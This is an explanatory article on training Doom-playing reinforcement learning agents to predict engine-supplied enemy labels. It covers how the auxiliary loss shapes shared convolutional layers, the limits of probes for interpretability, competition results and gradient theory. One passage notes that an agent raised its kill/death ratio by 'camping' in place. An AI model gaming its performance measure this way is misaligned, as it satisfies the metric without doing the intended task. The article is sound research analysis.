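# Training game-playing agents to predict labelled game features: effects on convolutional layers, learning speed and interpretability

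## How an agent learns from pixels and what a labelled target adds

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher numerical reward. When such an agent plays a video game from pixels, its input is the image on the screen, without a map, a list of opponents or coordinates. The game engine holds that information, and researchers can use it during training by also teaching the agent's neural network to predict some of it from the same image. The best-known example is *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016), in which an agent for the first-person shooter Doom had to predict whether an enemy was on the screen.

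The agent uses the same image-processing layers to play the game and to predict the labelled features, so adding the prediction task changes what those layers compute. This may speed up learning, and it may also make the layers easier for a person to interpret, but the two effects need different evidence.

### Observation, action and return

ViZDoom is a version of Doom that researchers use to test learning agents. In the simplest task that ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments* describes, the player stands against one wall of a bare rectangular room and a monster appears at a random point along the opposite wall. At each step the agent receives an observation (the current screen image) and chooses an action: move left, move right or shoot. It then receives a reward, gaining 106 points for killing the monster and losing 5 for each shot and 1 for each tic of game time (a thirty-fifth of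 a second). One hit kills the monster, and the episode ends when it dies or after 300 tics.

The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; Lample and Chaplot used 0.99. Suppose that each decision takes one tic and that shots land at once. An agent in line with the monster can shoot for a return of 106 − 5 − 1 = 100. An agent that must first take two steps to the right gets −1 − 0.99 + 0.9801 × 100, or about 96. One missed shot before those two steps lowers the return to about 89.

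A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value. When the agent is in line with the monster, shooting is worth 100, while stepping aside, stepping back and then shooting is worth 96. The agent gets information from the reward about where the monster is only through differences like this.

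Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate Q-values from the screens of Atari games, and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. Their method rests on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The network's own estimate for s′ therefore supplies a target y for its estimate in s, and training reduces the squared difference between the two:

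y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

L_RL = (y − Q(s, a))²

This is the squared temporal-difference loss, so called because it compares estimates from two successive moments. Suppose the network's estimate for a step to the right is 80. The agent loses 1 point for the step, and in the next frame the network's highest estimate for any action is 95. The target is −1 + 0.99 × 95 = 93.05, so the error is 13.05 and the update raises the estimate of 80. Early in training, the 95 is little better than a guess. Mnih and colleagues made training more stable by storing past experience in a replay memory and training on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar. They also made the agent explore by choosing actions at random, at first for every decision and later for a tenth of them.

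"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes the reward signal as a single number that is "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed". The delay between an action and the resulting reward can last thousands of steps.

### What a convolutional layer computes

The first layers of such a network are convolutional. Each contains a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the corresponding weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Each filter's results form a new grid, called a channel, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that responds to a monster's outline on the left of the screen also responds to it on the right.

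The network of Mnih and colleagues took four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input. The first layer had 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which moved four pixels at a time and produced 16 channels of 20 by 20 values. The second had 32 filters of 4 by 4, which moved two positions at a time and produced 32 channels of 9 by 9. A fully connected layer of 256 units then combined these values, and the last layer gave one Q-value per action. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016), in *ViZDoom*, trained competent agents on the shoot-the-monster task using a similar network with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each.

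Training adjusts every weight to lower the loss, so filters can come to detect useful patterns that nobody specified, provided those patterns help lower it. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) looked for the frames that most strongly activated individual filters in a network trained on Pong. Most filters in the first layer responded only to the paddle. Some in the second layer responded to the ball moving in a particular direction, and nearly all of those in the third tracked the ball and paddle together. The network learned these detectors from reward alone, so meaningful features do not require labels. The case for labels therefore depends on whether they produce such features sooner, more reliably or in a form better suited to the task.

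### Why one frame is not enough

Kempka and colleagues gave their agent only the latest frame, which was enough in a room where the monster never moves. A single frame is seldom enough elsewhere. In Pong, it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. In Doom, the player has a limited field of view, so an enemy behind the player exists in the engine but does not appear on the screen. Situations that call for different actions can therefore look identical. A task with this property is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

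DQN deals with the problem by stacking the last four frames into one input. The textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the stack as a short-term memory from which the network can infer approximate velocity. Anything older than four frames is lost. Hausknecht and Stone proposed the deep recurrent Q-network, DRQN, which reads one frame at a time and replaces the first layer after the convolutions with an LSTM, a layer that carries a list of numbers (its hidden state h) from each step to the next:

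h_t = LSTM(h_(t−1), o_t)

Here o_t is the current observation, and the network computes Q-values from h_t. DRQN played well on a version of Pong in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. Some of its LSTM units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off the paddle, which cannot be detected from a single frame. On nine ordinary Atari games, DRQN did about as well as DQN on average, so recurrence could replace frame stacking but did not improve performance in general.

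The choice between DQN and DRQN matters for labels because a label such as "an enemy is visible" describes a single frame. The convolutional layers in a DRQN process only that frame, while those in a DQN process several frames together, and the enemy may appear in only some of them. Lample and Chaplot built on DRQN and found it far better suited to the purpose.

### The auxiliary head and the joint loss

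To add the second task, a researcher attaches an auxiliary head, which is one or more extra layers that predict the label from the output of the convolutional layers. The part of the network that chooses actions uses the same output, so both tasks share the convolutional layers. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "auxiliary task" for arrangements like this, where an additional prediction has its own parameters and its errors flow back into the shared layers.

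For a yes/no label the head outputs a probability p that an enemy is visible. Write e = 1 if the engine reports an enemy in view and e = 0 if it does not. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L_label = −[e·log p + (1 − e)·log(1 − p)]

When an enemy is in view, predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Every frame has a correct label, including those from the first hours of training, when the agent has hardly hit anything.

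Joint training minimises the two losses together:

L = L_RL + λ·L_label

The loss weight λ sets how strongly the labels influence training. At zero the agent is an ordinary DQN or DRQN; at a very high value the shared layers learn mostly to detect enemies and little about playing the game. The right setting depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example above, the temporal-difference error of 13.05 gives the squared loss a slope of about 26 with respect to the Q-value, whereas the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the head's raw score never exceeds 1. Mnih and colleagues clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, which shrinks this mismatch. Echchahed and Castro list the need to tune such weights as a drawback of auxiliary tasks. They also point out a more basic drawback, the lack of any theoretical guarantee that an auxiliary task will help the main one.

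The action-choosing layers learn only from L_RL, and the head learns only from L_label. The shared layers receive both gradients, which may reinforce or oppose each other.

After training, the agent no longer receives the engine's labels. It can usually run without the prediction head too, because the layers that choose actions never took the head's output as input, but it keeps the convolutional weights that the labels helped to shape. Lample and Chaplot's complete agent, however, kept using its prediction of whether an enemy was visible. When it detected none, it switched to a separate network trained to explore the map.

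### Where labels come from

Kempka and colleagues list the player's health and ammunition among the variables directly available in ViZDoom from the start. Lample and Chaplot had to modify the engine to get a list of visible entities with each frame, but later versions made this unnecessary. In *ViZDoom Competitions*, Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) describe a feature that automatically marks the objects in the current view in a separate image, the labels buffer. They suggest using it for supervised learning, though bots in their competitions received only the plain screen. According to ViZDoom's *GameState* documentation, each label now includes the object's name, a category such as "Monster" or "Weapon", its position and velocity, and a bounding box. For the one-monster room, e is 1 if any label in the frame has the category "Monster". The same interface also lists objects throughout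 the game world, so a label taken from that list could refer to a monster behind a wall, whose presence cannot be determined from the current frame.

Atari games have no such interface, but the console's 128 bytes of memory completely describe the state of the game. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented disassemblies of the original programs to find out which bytes store what. They covered 308 variables across 22 games, including the position of the ball in Breakout and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge. They used the labels to test what networks had learned, but the same labels can also be used for training. *OCAtari* (2023) converts either the memory or the colours on the screen into a list of objects with categories and positions.

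All of these labels are privileged information, which some part of the system receives in training but the agent will not have when it acts. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work on supervised learning from 2009. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) includes extra camera views, simulator states and the advice of expert policies in this category, and shows that a useful signal need not reveal the full state. It supplies the privileged information as an input to the critic, which estimates values during training and is not used to choose actions afterwards. An auxiliary head instead uses the privileged information as a target, so the network has to work it out from pixels.

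### Readable, used, localised

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a trained network has learned.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations (the values its units output) to test whether those values are enough to predict some fact. The network stays frozen while the probe trains.

A saliency map is a picture that marks the input pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive. If that output is the value of shooting, the map should ideally highlight the monster and leave the wall dark.

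In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal activation and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. In activation patching, for example, the researcher runs the network on two images and copies selected activations from one run into the other.

A probe and an auxiliary head can have the same form, but only the auxiliary head passes its gradient back into the rest of the network. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence about what a network learned when trained for another purpose, while an auxiliary head's accuracy shows that training on the label worked.

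Discussions of agents like the Doom player often conflate three claims about a feature such as "an enemy is visible". The weakest is that the feature is readable, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the classifier must be simple because a powerful enough one could compute the feature itself, which would make the claim trivial. Even a linear probe can overstate what a network has learned. Anand and colleagues probed a convolutional network with random, untrained weights, and on Breakout it scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.17 for always guessing the most common value. Much of what a probe finds may already have been easy to extract from the pixels.

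A stronger claim is that the policy uses the feature, so that the agent would act differently if the internal signal changed. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes and found that a probe's accuracy could be a poor guide to whether the network used the information. In the final layers, probes on the parts of the network that correspond to the shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, but patching changed the answer from one to two. The network was a transformer and played no games, but a Doom agent could show the same mismatch. Its layers might register every enemy while its decision to fire depended on something else, such as movement near the centre of the screen. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)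 cites similar evidence that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how important the information is to the task. That evidence comes from amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on behaviour.

The remaining claim is that the feature is localised, meaning that it sits in an identifiable place, such as one channel. A feature need not be localised, because a network can distribute a concept over many units, as researchers were already describing in 1986 (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Localisation sometimes occurs without labels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning, and finds its plan of future moves in particular channels, where a person can read it without a probe.

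The label loss directly affects only one of the three properties, readability. It falls whenever the head predicts better, whether or not the layers that choose actions use the same signal, and whether that signal is in one channel or spread across all of them.

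## The Doom experiment with enemy labels

Lample and Chaplot wanted to build a bot for deathmatch, the form of Doom in which players score by killing one another. They turned to labels after an ordinary DRQN failed at it. They used two versions of the game, both against Doom's built-in bots. In the limited version, the agent always played on the same map and had only a rocket launcher, whose slow rockets can kill the player who fires them at a nearby wall. In the full version, the agent started with a pistol and could pick up other weapons. It trained on ten maps and was tested on three others.

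The DRQN had coped with simple scenarios in which it could only turn or attack. In deathmatch, it fired all the time, whether or not there was anyone to hit. Lample and Chaplot tried penalizing it for using ammunition, but the agent kept firing when the penalty was small and never fired when it was large.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that an enemy is in view in a tenth of all frames, that a shot fired then has a 20% chance of a kill, and that a kill earns 1 point. For an agent that cannot tell these frames from the rest, a shot has an average 2% chance of a kill. Its best policy is to fire in every frame if the penalty per shot is 0.01 points, and never to fire if the penalty is 0.05. With the 0.05 penalty, an agent that can recognise an enemy gains an average of 0.15 points per shot when one is in view and loses 0.05 when none is. The penalty therefore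 teaches the agent to limit its shots to frames with an enemy only if the network can already recognise those frames.

Lample and Chaplot concluded that their agents could not detect enemies accurately. They inferred this from the agents' behaviour and did not measure what the DRQN's layers represented. The agents could also have fired just as wildly if the layers represented enemies well enough but the rest of the network failed to connect them with a reward that arrived many frames after the shot. A probe on the layers would have tested the diagnosis.

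### From one frame to two outputs

The network takes one colour frame at a time. Doom renders the frame at 440 by 225 pixels, a widescreen format that widens the field of view from 90 to 108 degrees. The researchers then shrink it to 108 by 60. An enemy 12 pixels wide on the original screen becomes about 3 pixels wide, so the network has few pixels from which to detect a distant enemy. Greyscale images made training faster, but the agent played worse with them.

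Two convolutional layers process the frame and feed two branches. In one, an LSTM produces a score for each action. In the other, a fully connected layer of 512 units leads to k outputs, one per label. The modified engine supplied a yes/no value for each kind of object, including health packs, weapons and ammunition, but Lample and Chaplot used only the value for enemies.

In the AAAI conference version of the paper, Lample and Chaplot add that the LSTM receives only the convolutional output, not the game features directly.

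Other parts of the training also helped with the scarcity of kills. The agent gained a little reward for picking up objects and lost a little for taking damage or using ammunition. The LSTM learned from short sequences of stored frames. The first four frames only filled its memory, and the errors on the next five updated the weights.

### Double the score after 65 hours

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lample and Chaplot trained the network with and without them on the limited deathmatch and plotted its K/D ratio (kills divided by deaths) against training time. After 65 hours, the best ratio was below 2.0 without labels and above 4.0 with them. They write that the labels also dramatically improved results in every other scenario they tried, but they give figures only for this one.

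The comparison covers only the network that fights, without the complete agent's separate exploration network, so the agent did not use its enemy predictions to choose actions during play. Any gain from the labels must therefore have come through the shared layers. A plausible reason for such a gain is that every frame has a correct label for enemies, while informative rewards are rare.

It is less clear whether the labels made learning faster or raised the level the agent could eventually reach. In *Arnold*, a short companion paper on the agent of the same name, Chaplot and Lample (2017) put the training time for the limited deathmatch at about three days on two graphics processors, so sixty-five hours is close to a full run by their standards. But the network without labels, which had reached only half the score, may still have been improving, and might have caught up with another week.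 The labelled network was clearly ahead at the end of the time allowed, which is what matters to someone with a fixed amount of training time. Measuring in hours also includes the extra computation for its second branch, so the comparison does not favour it in that respect.

The K/D ratio suits the problem that the labels were meant to solve, because deaths include suicides and an agent that fires rockets at random lowers its ratio when it kills itself. But an agent can also raise its ratio by "camping", staying in one place and waiting for enemies to come. Lample and Chaplot saw this behaviour when they trained a single network for the whole deathmatch, so they report kills as well as the ratio in most of their results. For the comparison with and without labels, they report only the ratio, so part of the gain could come from more cautious play, with fewer deaths but no more kills.

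It is hard to judge how much of the difference is luck. Training runs of the same network can end with quite different scores, depending on the random initial weights and on what the agent meets early on. Lample and Chaplot mention no repeated runs and give no error bars. Chaplot's doctoral thesis, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), repeats the same figures without new runs. The score doubled, and I would be surprised if that were all noise, but we cannot tell the size of the effect from a single pair of curves.

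In *Deep Reinforcement Learning agents playing DOOM*, the slides of a student project, Kashtanova and Hurault (2019) report that they replicated the paper's main results. They also added an enemy-detection output to a different kind of Doom agent, one that learns to predict its own future health, ammunition and kills, and they list this among their improvements. The slides provide some independent support, but they add little to the estimate of the labels' effect because they contain learning curves and no table of scores with and without labels.

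Lample and Chaplot also don't report the loss weight λ. They describe the total loss only as a combination of its two parts. The README of *Arnold*, the code they later released, lists dozens of settings, but neither a weight for the label loss nor a random seed. The simplest reading is that they added the two losses with equal weight. This is plausible because the README lists a limit of 1 on the temporal-difference error. If the limit works as it usually does in a DQN, a single error in a Q-value cannot affect the network much more than a single error in the enemy prediction. It remains unknown whether another weight would have done better, or whether the gain depends on this one.

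### Does the benefit come from sharing the filters?

Lample and Chaplot also tried training a separate network to detect enemies and feeding its predictions into the agent's LSTM. This agent did no better than the original DRQN, so they inferred that sharing the convolutional layers was decisive.

The result fits that inference, but the two designs differ in more than whether they share layers. A separate detector of this kind signals to the LSTM that an enemy is somewhere on the screen, but the agent also needs the enemy's position to aim. Shared layers can provide this because a filter that responds to enemies produces high values where they appear, and the label loss encourages such filters even though the label contains no position. Lample and Chaplot explain the faster learning in a similar way, saying that once detection is accurate, the LSTM receives features that often carry the enemies'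 positions as well as their presence.

Perhaps the separate detector failed because it passed too little information to the LSTM. A fairer test would have been to give the LSTM the detector's whole convolutional output. Another would have been to train the convolutional layers on labels, freeze them, and then train the rest of the agent on reward. If either had worked as well as joint training, the benefit would have come from having good enemy features, and the agent would not have needed to learn them together with the game.

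The signal brought no improvement, which is puzzling because even a single yes/no input showing whether an enemy is visible should have helped with the original problem, at least by letting the agent stop firing at empty corridors. The separate network may have been a poor detector, or the LSTM may have made little use of one extra input among thousands. Lample and Chaplot report neither the detector's accuracy nor the agent's scores, so it is hard to tell why the signal didn't help.

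Their attempt to combine the label with a DQN ran into a different problem, because the network's input is a stack of frames but the label refers only to the last one. When an enemy has just stepped behind a wall, the same filters still pick up its shape in the earlier frames, but the correct answer is now "no". Detection accuracy never rose above 70%, even with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them.

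A DQN's design does not rule out learning the task, because the first layer has separate weights for each frame and some filters could ignore the older ones. The 70% ceiling on detection therefore resulted from training, and a label better matched to the input, such as "an enemy appears in any of these frames", might have avoided the problem. Lample and Chaplot do not report how well the DQN played when trained with the label.

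At the end of their analysis, they suggest that joint training might help any DQN, even if the second task is unrelated, such as classifying images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in a hundred categories. They did not test this, but the experiment would separate two explanations of the gain. If classifying photographs helped a Doom agent as much as predicting enemy labels did, the benefit would come from better general-purpose filters and have little to do with knowledge of enemies.

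### How good is 90% accuracy?

The labelled DRQN reached its best detection accuracy, 90%, within a few hours, whereas training the whole agent took up to a week. Lample and Chaplot therefore used early accuracy to reject bad configurations without waiting for the agent to learn to play, since low accuracy meant that the LSTM could not be receiving much information about enemies. Accuracy quickly settled at 90% with dropout and 70% without it. They inferred that dropout was important, and the K/D curves from longer training supported this.

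Being able to choose settings by detection accuracy is a useful by-product of the labels, but it carries two risks. Detection accuracy is a guide to feature quality only while the loss weight stays fixed, because a higher weight can improve detection while making play worse. The method also works only for the labelled network. If the researchers chose settings this way and then trained the unlabelled network with the same settings, the unlabelled network had no comparable tuning, which may explain some of the gap between 2.0 and 4.0. The researchers do not describe any separate tuning for it.

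The 90% accuracy is hard to judge because Lample and Chaplot do not report how often an enemy is on the screen. If enemies appear in half of all frames, a detector that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so 90% is a large improvement. If they appear in a tenth of frames, a detector that always predicts "no enemy" reaches 90% without using the image. If they appear in a fifth of frames, a detector could miss the enemies in half of those frames, raise no false alarms, and still reach 90%.

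The network without dropout and the network with stacked frames had different problems, yet both stopped at 70% accuracy. One possible reason is that the more common answer was correct in about 70% of frames and both networks had learned little more than to give it. In that case, the good detector removed two thirds of the errors that always giving that answer would produce. But the match may be a coincidence, and the share of frames with enemies would have changed during training as the agent got better at finding opponents. Separate rates for missed enemies and false alarms would have settled the question.

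Even excellent detection rates would show only that a fairly powerful classifier, with a hidden layer of 512 units, can detect enemies from the output of the shared layers. A linear probe might do worse. Lample and Chaplot did not train any probe on the unlabelled network, so they did not measure how much easier the labels made it to detect enemies from those layers. They also show no images of filters or saliency maps. In the introduction to the AAAI version, they call joint training "critical in guiding the convolutional layers of the network to detect enemies". The playing and detection scores make this likely, but they don't show what individual filters respond to.

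Dropout complicates the search for an "enemy channel" in this network. The README of *Arnold* gives a dropout rate of 0.5 on the convolutional output, so a detector that relied on a single value there would lose it in about half of all training updates. Training therefore favours spreading the information over many values, which could be at neighbouring positions in one channel or in many different channels.

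### The detector as a switch

The complete agent also uses the enemy prediction to switch between fighting and exploring. The fighting network chooses the action only if it detects an enemy and the agent has ammunition. Otherwise, a plain DQN chooses. Lample and Chaplot trained this DQN to explore a map without enemies, rewarding it for picking up items and covering distance. It can only move forward, turn left or turn right.

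The exploration network cannot shoot, so the complete agent cannot fire when the detector reports no enemy. A hand-written rule thus enforces the restraint that the DRQN had failed to learn. Changing the detector's output would change the agent's behaviour, but only because of this rule, so it would not show whether the fighting network's own action scores depend on the same information. If the detector misses an enemy during a fight, the agent immediately starts exploring instead.

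On the limited map, adding the exploration network raised the K/D ratio from 4.64 to 5.52 in a 15-minute test, but kills fell from 167 to 138 and deaths from 36 to 25. Frags, which are kills minus suicides, fell from 152 to 128, so the agent got worse by that measure. The improvement in the K/D ratio is also small enough to be due to chance. With 30 deaths instead of 25, the ratio would have been 4.6, and with 20 it would have been 6.9. The evidence is better for the full deathmatch, where the agent had to search for weapons. There the exploration network increased kills and raised the K/D ratio from 2.83 to 4.58 on the training maps and from 3.12 to 6.94 on the test maps.

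### Against people and other bots

Lample and Chaplot compared the complete agent with 20 human players. In the first test, the people and the agent played separately against ten of Doom's own bots for three minutes on the limited map. The people averaged 12.6 kills and 8.3 deaths, a kill-to-death ratio of 1.52. The agent averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths. Its published ratio is 5.12, but dividing those averages gives 5.52. All of the agent's counts are exactly a fifth of those from the 15-minute test with the exploration network, so they appear to come from that session. In the second test, people and the agent played in the same game for five minutes. The agent won, with a ratio of 1.33 against the people's 0.49.

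More than two fifths of the human deaths in the first test were suicides, which suggests that many of the players were not used to firing a rocket launcher at close range. The agent had trained for days on that map, but Lample and Chaplot do not report how experienced the players were or how long they had practised. In the first version of the abstract, they claim that the agent outperforms "humans". They changed this to "average humans" in the AAAI version, which is the strongest claim the test can support.

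The agent faced stronger opponents in the Visual Doom AI Competition. Wydmuch and colleagues organised the competition, with one track on a known map and another on unknown maps, and ranked the bots by frags. Lample and Chaplot entered Arnold in 2016 and two revised versions, Arnold2 and Arnold4, in 2017.

| Year and track | Entry | Place | Frags | Best rival's frags | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
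| 2016, known map | Arnold | 2nd | 413 | 559 (F1) | 2.45 |
| 2016, unknown maps | Arnold | 2nd | 164 | 256 (IntelAct) | 33.4 |
| 2017, known map | Arnold2 | 2nd | 245 | 248 (Marvin) | 1.08 |
| 2017, unknown maps | Arnold4 | 1st | 275 | 273 (YanShi) | 1.25 |

Arnold's ratio of 33.4 was due in large part to its constant crouching. The other bots could not aim up or down, so many of their shots missed, and Arnold died only five times in two hours. Inverse's *Inside the One Bot A.I. Rebellion From Hell* described the crouching as something the agent had learned, but according to Wydmuch and colleagues, its creators had programmed it in. Chaplot and Lample themselves thought that crouching probably explained the high ratio, and added that it slowed the agent down and reduced its frags. After the organisers banned crouching in 2017, the ratio fell to about 1, though the opponents had also improved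 and the new maps were smaller.

Neither year's results isolate the effect of the labels. F1, which won the first track in 2016, used no enemy detector, and its creators trained it against gradually stronger opponents. Arnold also trained against weak enemies first. TUHO, a bot with an architecture like Arnold's, used a separate detector trained on hand-labelled images, and turned and fired whenever the detector found an enemy. It came third on the unknown maps with 51 frags, well behind Arnold. This is consistent with the idea that sharing the layers matters, but the two bots differed in many other ways.

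In the 2017 statistics, Wydmuch and colleagues measured the original problem more directly by recording each bot's detection precision, the percentage of its attacks made while another player was visible. Arnold2 and Arnold4 no longer had the exploration network, so no switch kept them from firing at nothing. Arnold2 scored 64.3%, the highest in its track by half a point, and Arnold4 scored 55.2%. People usually score close to 100%. Training on enemy labels had evidently not stopped the agents from shooting at empty space, although a few of these shots may have been sensible attempts to hit an opponent who had just moved out of sight.

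IntelAct did slightly better than Arnold4 on the same maps, with 60.0%, and it was trained to predict its own future health and ammunition, without enemy labels. YanShi combined an object detector, trained on the engine's labels, with the decision-making code of F1 for one track and of IntelAct for the other. It scored 41.3% on the known map and 76.4% on the unknown ones. The maps also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that a detector's effect on shooting depends heavily on how the rest of the system uses its output.

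The organisers' judgement of the bots was much less favourable than the results of the test with 20 players. In 2016, they found that no agent came close to human competence. The bots aimed and shot reasonably well but defended, escaped and explored poorly, and they did not chase opponents who left their view, as though they had no memory. Chaplot acknowledged in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that year that people have natural advantages in chasing and dodging enemies. The 2017 bots were stronger, but one of the organisers could still beat all of them consistently and by a wide margin.

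## What theory says about gradients in shared layers

Lample and Chaplot attributed their agent's improvement to the convolutional layers that the two tasks shared. During training, the tasks can affect each other in those layers only through their gradients.

### Two errors reach the same filter

Let w be the weights of one filter in the first layer and f_i its output at position i of the image. Halving the squared temporal-difference loss, to L_RL = ½(y − Q)², makes its slope with respect to Q simply Q − y. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the auxiliary head's raw score g (the number that the head converts into the probability p) is p − e. By the chain rule, the gradient of the joint loss is

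∂L/∂w = Σ_i [(Q − y)·∂Q/∂f_i + λ·(p − e)·∂g/∂f_i] · ∂f_i/∂w

The target y counts as a constant here, as is usual in Q-learning. The last factor, ∂f_i/∂w, is the image patch under the filter at position i, or zero if the filter's output there is zero. Each update therefore adds a weighted sum of image patches to the filter.

Each term in the brackets is an error multiplied by a sensitivity. The value term is the error in the Q-value times the effect of the filter's output on that Q-value, and the label term has the same form. If a head's predictions don't depend on a filter's output, the filter therefore gets no gradient from that head, however wrong the predictions are. In a DRQN, the Q-value also depends on earlier frames through the LSTM, so the value term includes patches from those frames.

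### A feature that mistakes brightness for an enemy

A toy example shows the two terms at work. A single feature replaces the convolutional layers:

f = w1·enemy + w2·brightness

Both inputs are either 0 or 1, and the weights start at (0.1, 0.5), so the feature mostly measures brightness. The agent fires in every frame. It estimates the value of the shot as Q = 0.2f and the probability that an enemy is visible as p = sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The loss weight λ is 1. The example leaves out bootstrapping, so the target y is the immediate reward, 1 for a kill and 0 otherwise.

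In a bright frame with an enemy and no kill, f is 0.6, Q is 0.12 and p is 0.646. The value gradient on each weight is 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024, and the label gradient is 0.646 − 1 = −0.354. In a bright frame without an enemy, the enemy input is 0, so only the brightness weight receives a gradient.

| Bright frame | Value gradient on w1, w2 | Label gradient on w1, w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy, no kill | +0.024, +0.024 | −0.354, −0.354 |
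| No enemy | 0, +0.020 | 0, +0.622 |
| Sum of these two | +0.024, +0.044 | −0.354, +0.268 |
| Enemy, kill | −0.176, −0.176 | −0.354, −0.354 |

Training moves each weight against its gradient. Over the first two frames, the label loss therefore raises the enemy weight and lowers the brightness weight. The value loss lowers both, because the agent predicted a small reward from each shot and received none. The joint gradient is −0.330 on the enemy weight and +0.312 on the brightness weight, so both weights move in the same direction as they would under the label loss alone.

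Now suppose that one frame in fifty brings a reward. As in the earlier example of the ammunition penalty, an enemy appears in a tenth of frames and a fifth of the shots at it kill it. Suppose also that all fifty frames are bright. Of these, 45 are empty, four show an enemy that survives and one shows a kill. The four misses cancel more than half of the kill's effect on the enemy weight, leaving an average value gradient of −0.0016. The average label gradient is −0.035, about 22 times as large.

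Training on the value loss alone would eventually reach the right weights, because that loss is lowest at (1, 0), where Q equals the true average reward of 0.2 with an enemy in view and 0 without. If each update uses the average gradient with a step size of 1 and the Q-head keeps its weight of 0.2, the enemy weight takes about 208 updates to rise from 0.1 to 0.55, halfway to its target, compared with 8 when the label loss is added.

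Most of that gap comes from scale, since a step size of 20 would cut the 208 updates to about 10. But an agent learning from individual frames could not safely use such large steps, because a single kill would move both weights by 3.5. The labels supply a strong gradient that does not depend on rare events, which is a more robust advantage than the ratio of 208 to 8. The toy example also gives the network an "enemy" input, which a real convolutional network has to construct from pixels.

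### What value learning builds without labels

A similar product of error and sensitivity appears in the most detailed theory of how auxiliary tasks change an agent's features, by Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*. They write the agent's value estimates as V = Φv. The matrix Φ has a row for each state and a column for each of K features, and v holds the weights of the value head. Temporal-difference learning then changes the features at the rate

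dΦ/dt = α·(R + γPΦv − Φv)·vᵀ

Here α is the learning rate, R lists the expected reward in each state, and P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error in each state. When rewards are rare, the network can predict values near zero by shrinking v, but a small v also makes every change to the features small. An agent that has not yet found any reward may therefore almost stop learning features.

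To see what auxiliary tasks change, Lyle and Rowland attach many extra heads to the same features, give them random weights and freeze those weights. They then let the number of heads go to infinity. If every head predicts the agent's ordinary value function and there is no reward, the equation becomes

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

where I is the identity matrix. All the features fade, but not equally fast. The slowest to fade are patterns that vary little from one state to the next as the agent moves around. These are the leading eigenvectors of P, and the K features come to span the same space as the first K of them. The features thus pick up information about which states lead to which, even though the agent has never received a reward. They still shrink towards zero, which Lyle and Rowland regard as a danger in games with sparse rewards.

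Their remedy is to have each head predict the future sum of a different, randomly generated reward. The features then converge to (I − γP)⁻¹Z, where Z is a random matrix, and do not vanish. A version of DQN with these heads added generally did well on games with sparse rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge and a version of Pong that hid the negative rewards, but it was unstable on Seaquest.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that the policy never changes, every state is updated at once, and each state's features can change independently of the others. In a convolutional layer, however, updating a filter for one image changes its response to every image that contains a similar patch. The theory's predictions also depend on freezing the heads. In a small simulated maze where the heads also learned, a feature at first resembled the smooth patterns that the theory predicts but later settled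 into a jagged one.

Lyle and Rowland leave open what happens when the auxiliary task is not a value function, as with an enemy label, but their equation suggests part of the answer. A label head with weights u and squared error adds the term λ(e − Φu)uᵀ, where e now lists the label of every state. This term stays active until the head predicts correctly, even if the agent has never been rewarded, so it can maintain the features while the value term is inactive. But it does not contain P, so the label alone gives the features no information about which states follow which. At any moment, it also changes every feature in proportion to the same list of errors, so a single yes/no label adds little variety to the features.

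The danger of idle features may be smaller than this analysis implies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that a single update can build useful features from reward-based targets alone, provided the targets contain a strong enough signal. They study two-layer networks on specially constructed multi-stage tasks, where the correct values depend on hidden quadratic functions of a d-dimensional observation. Updating all the weights moves the network's prediction 2(d + 1) times as far towards the correct quadratic function as updating the output layer alone.

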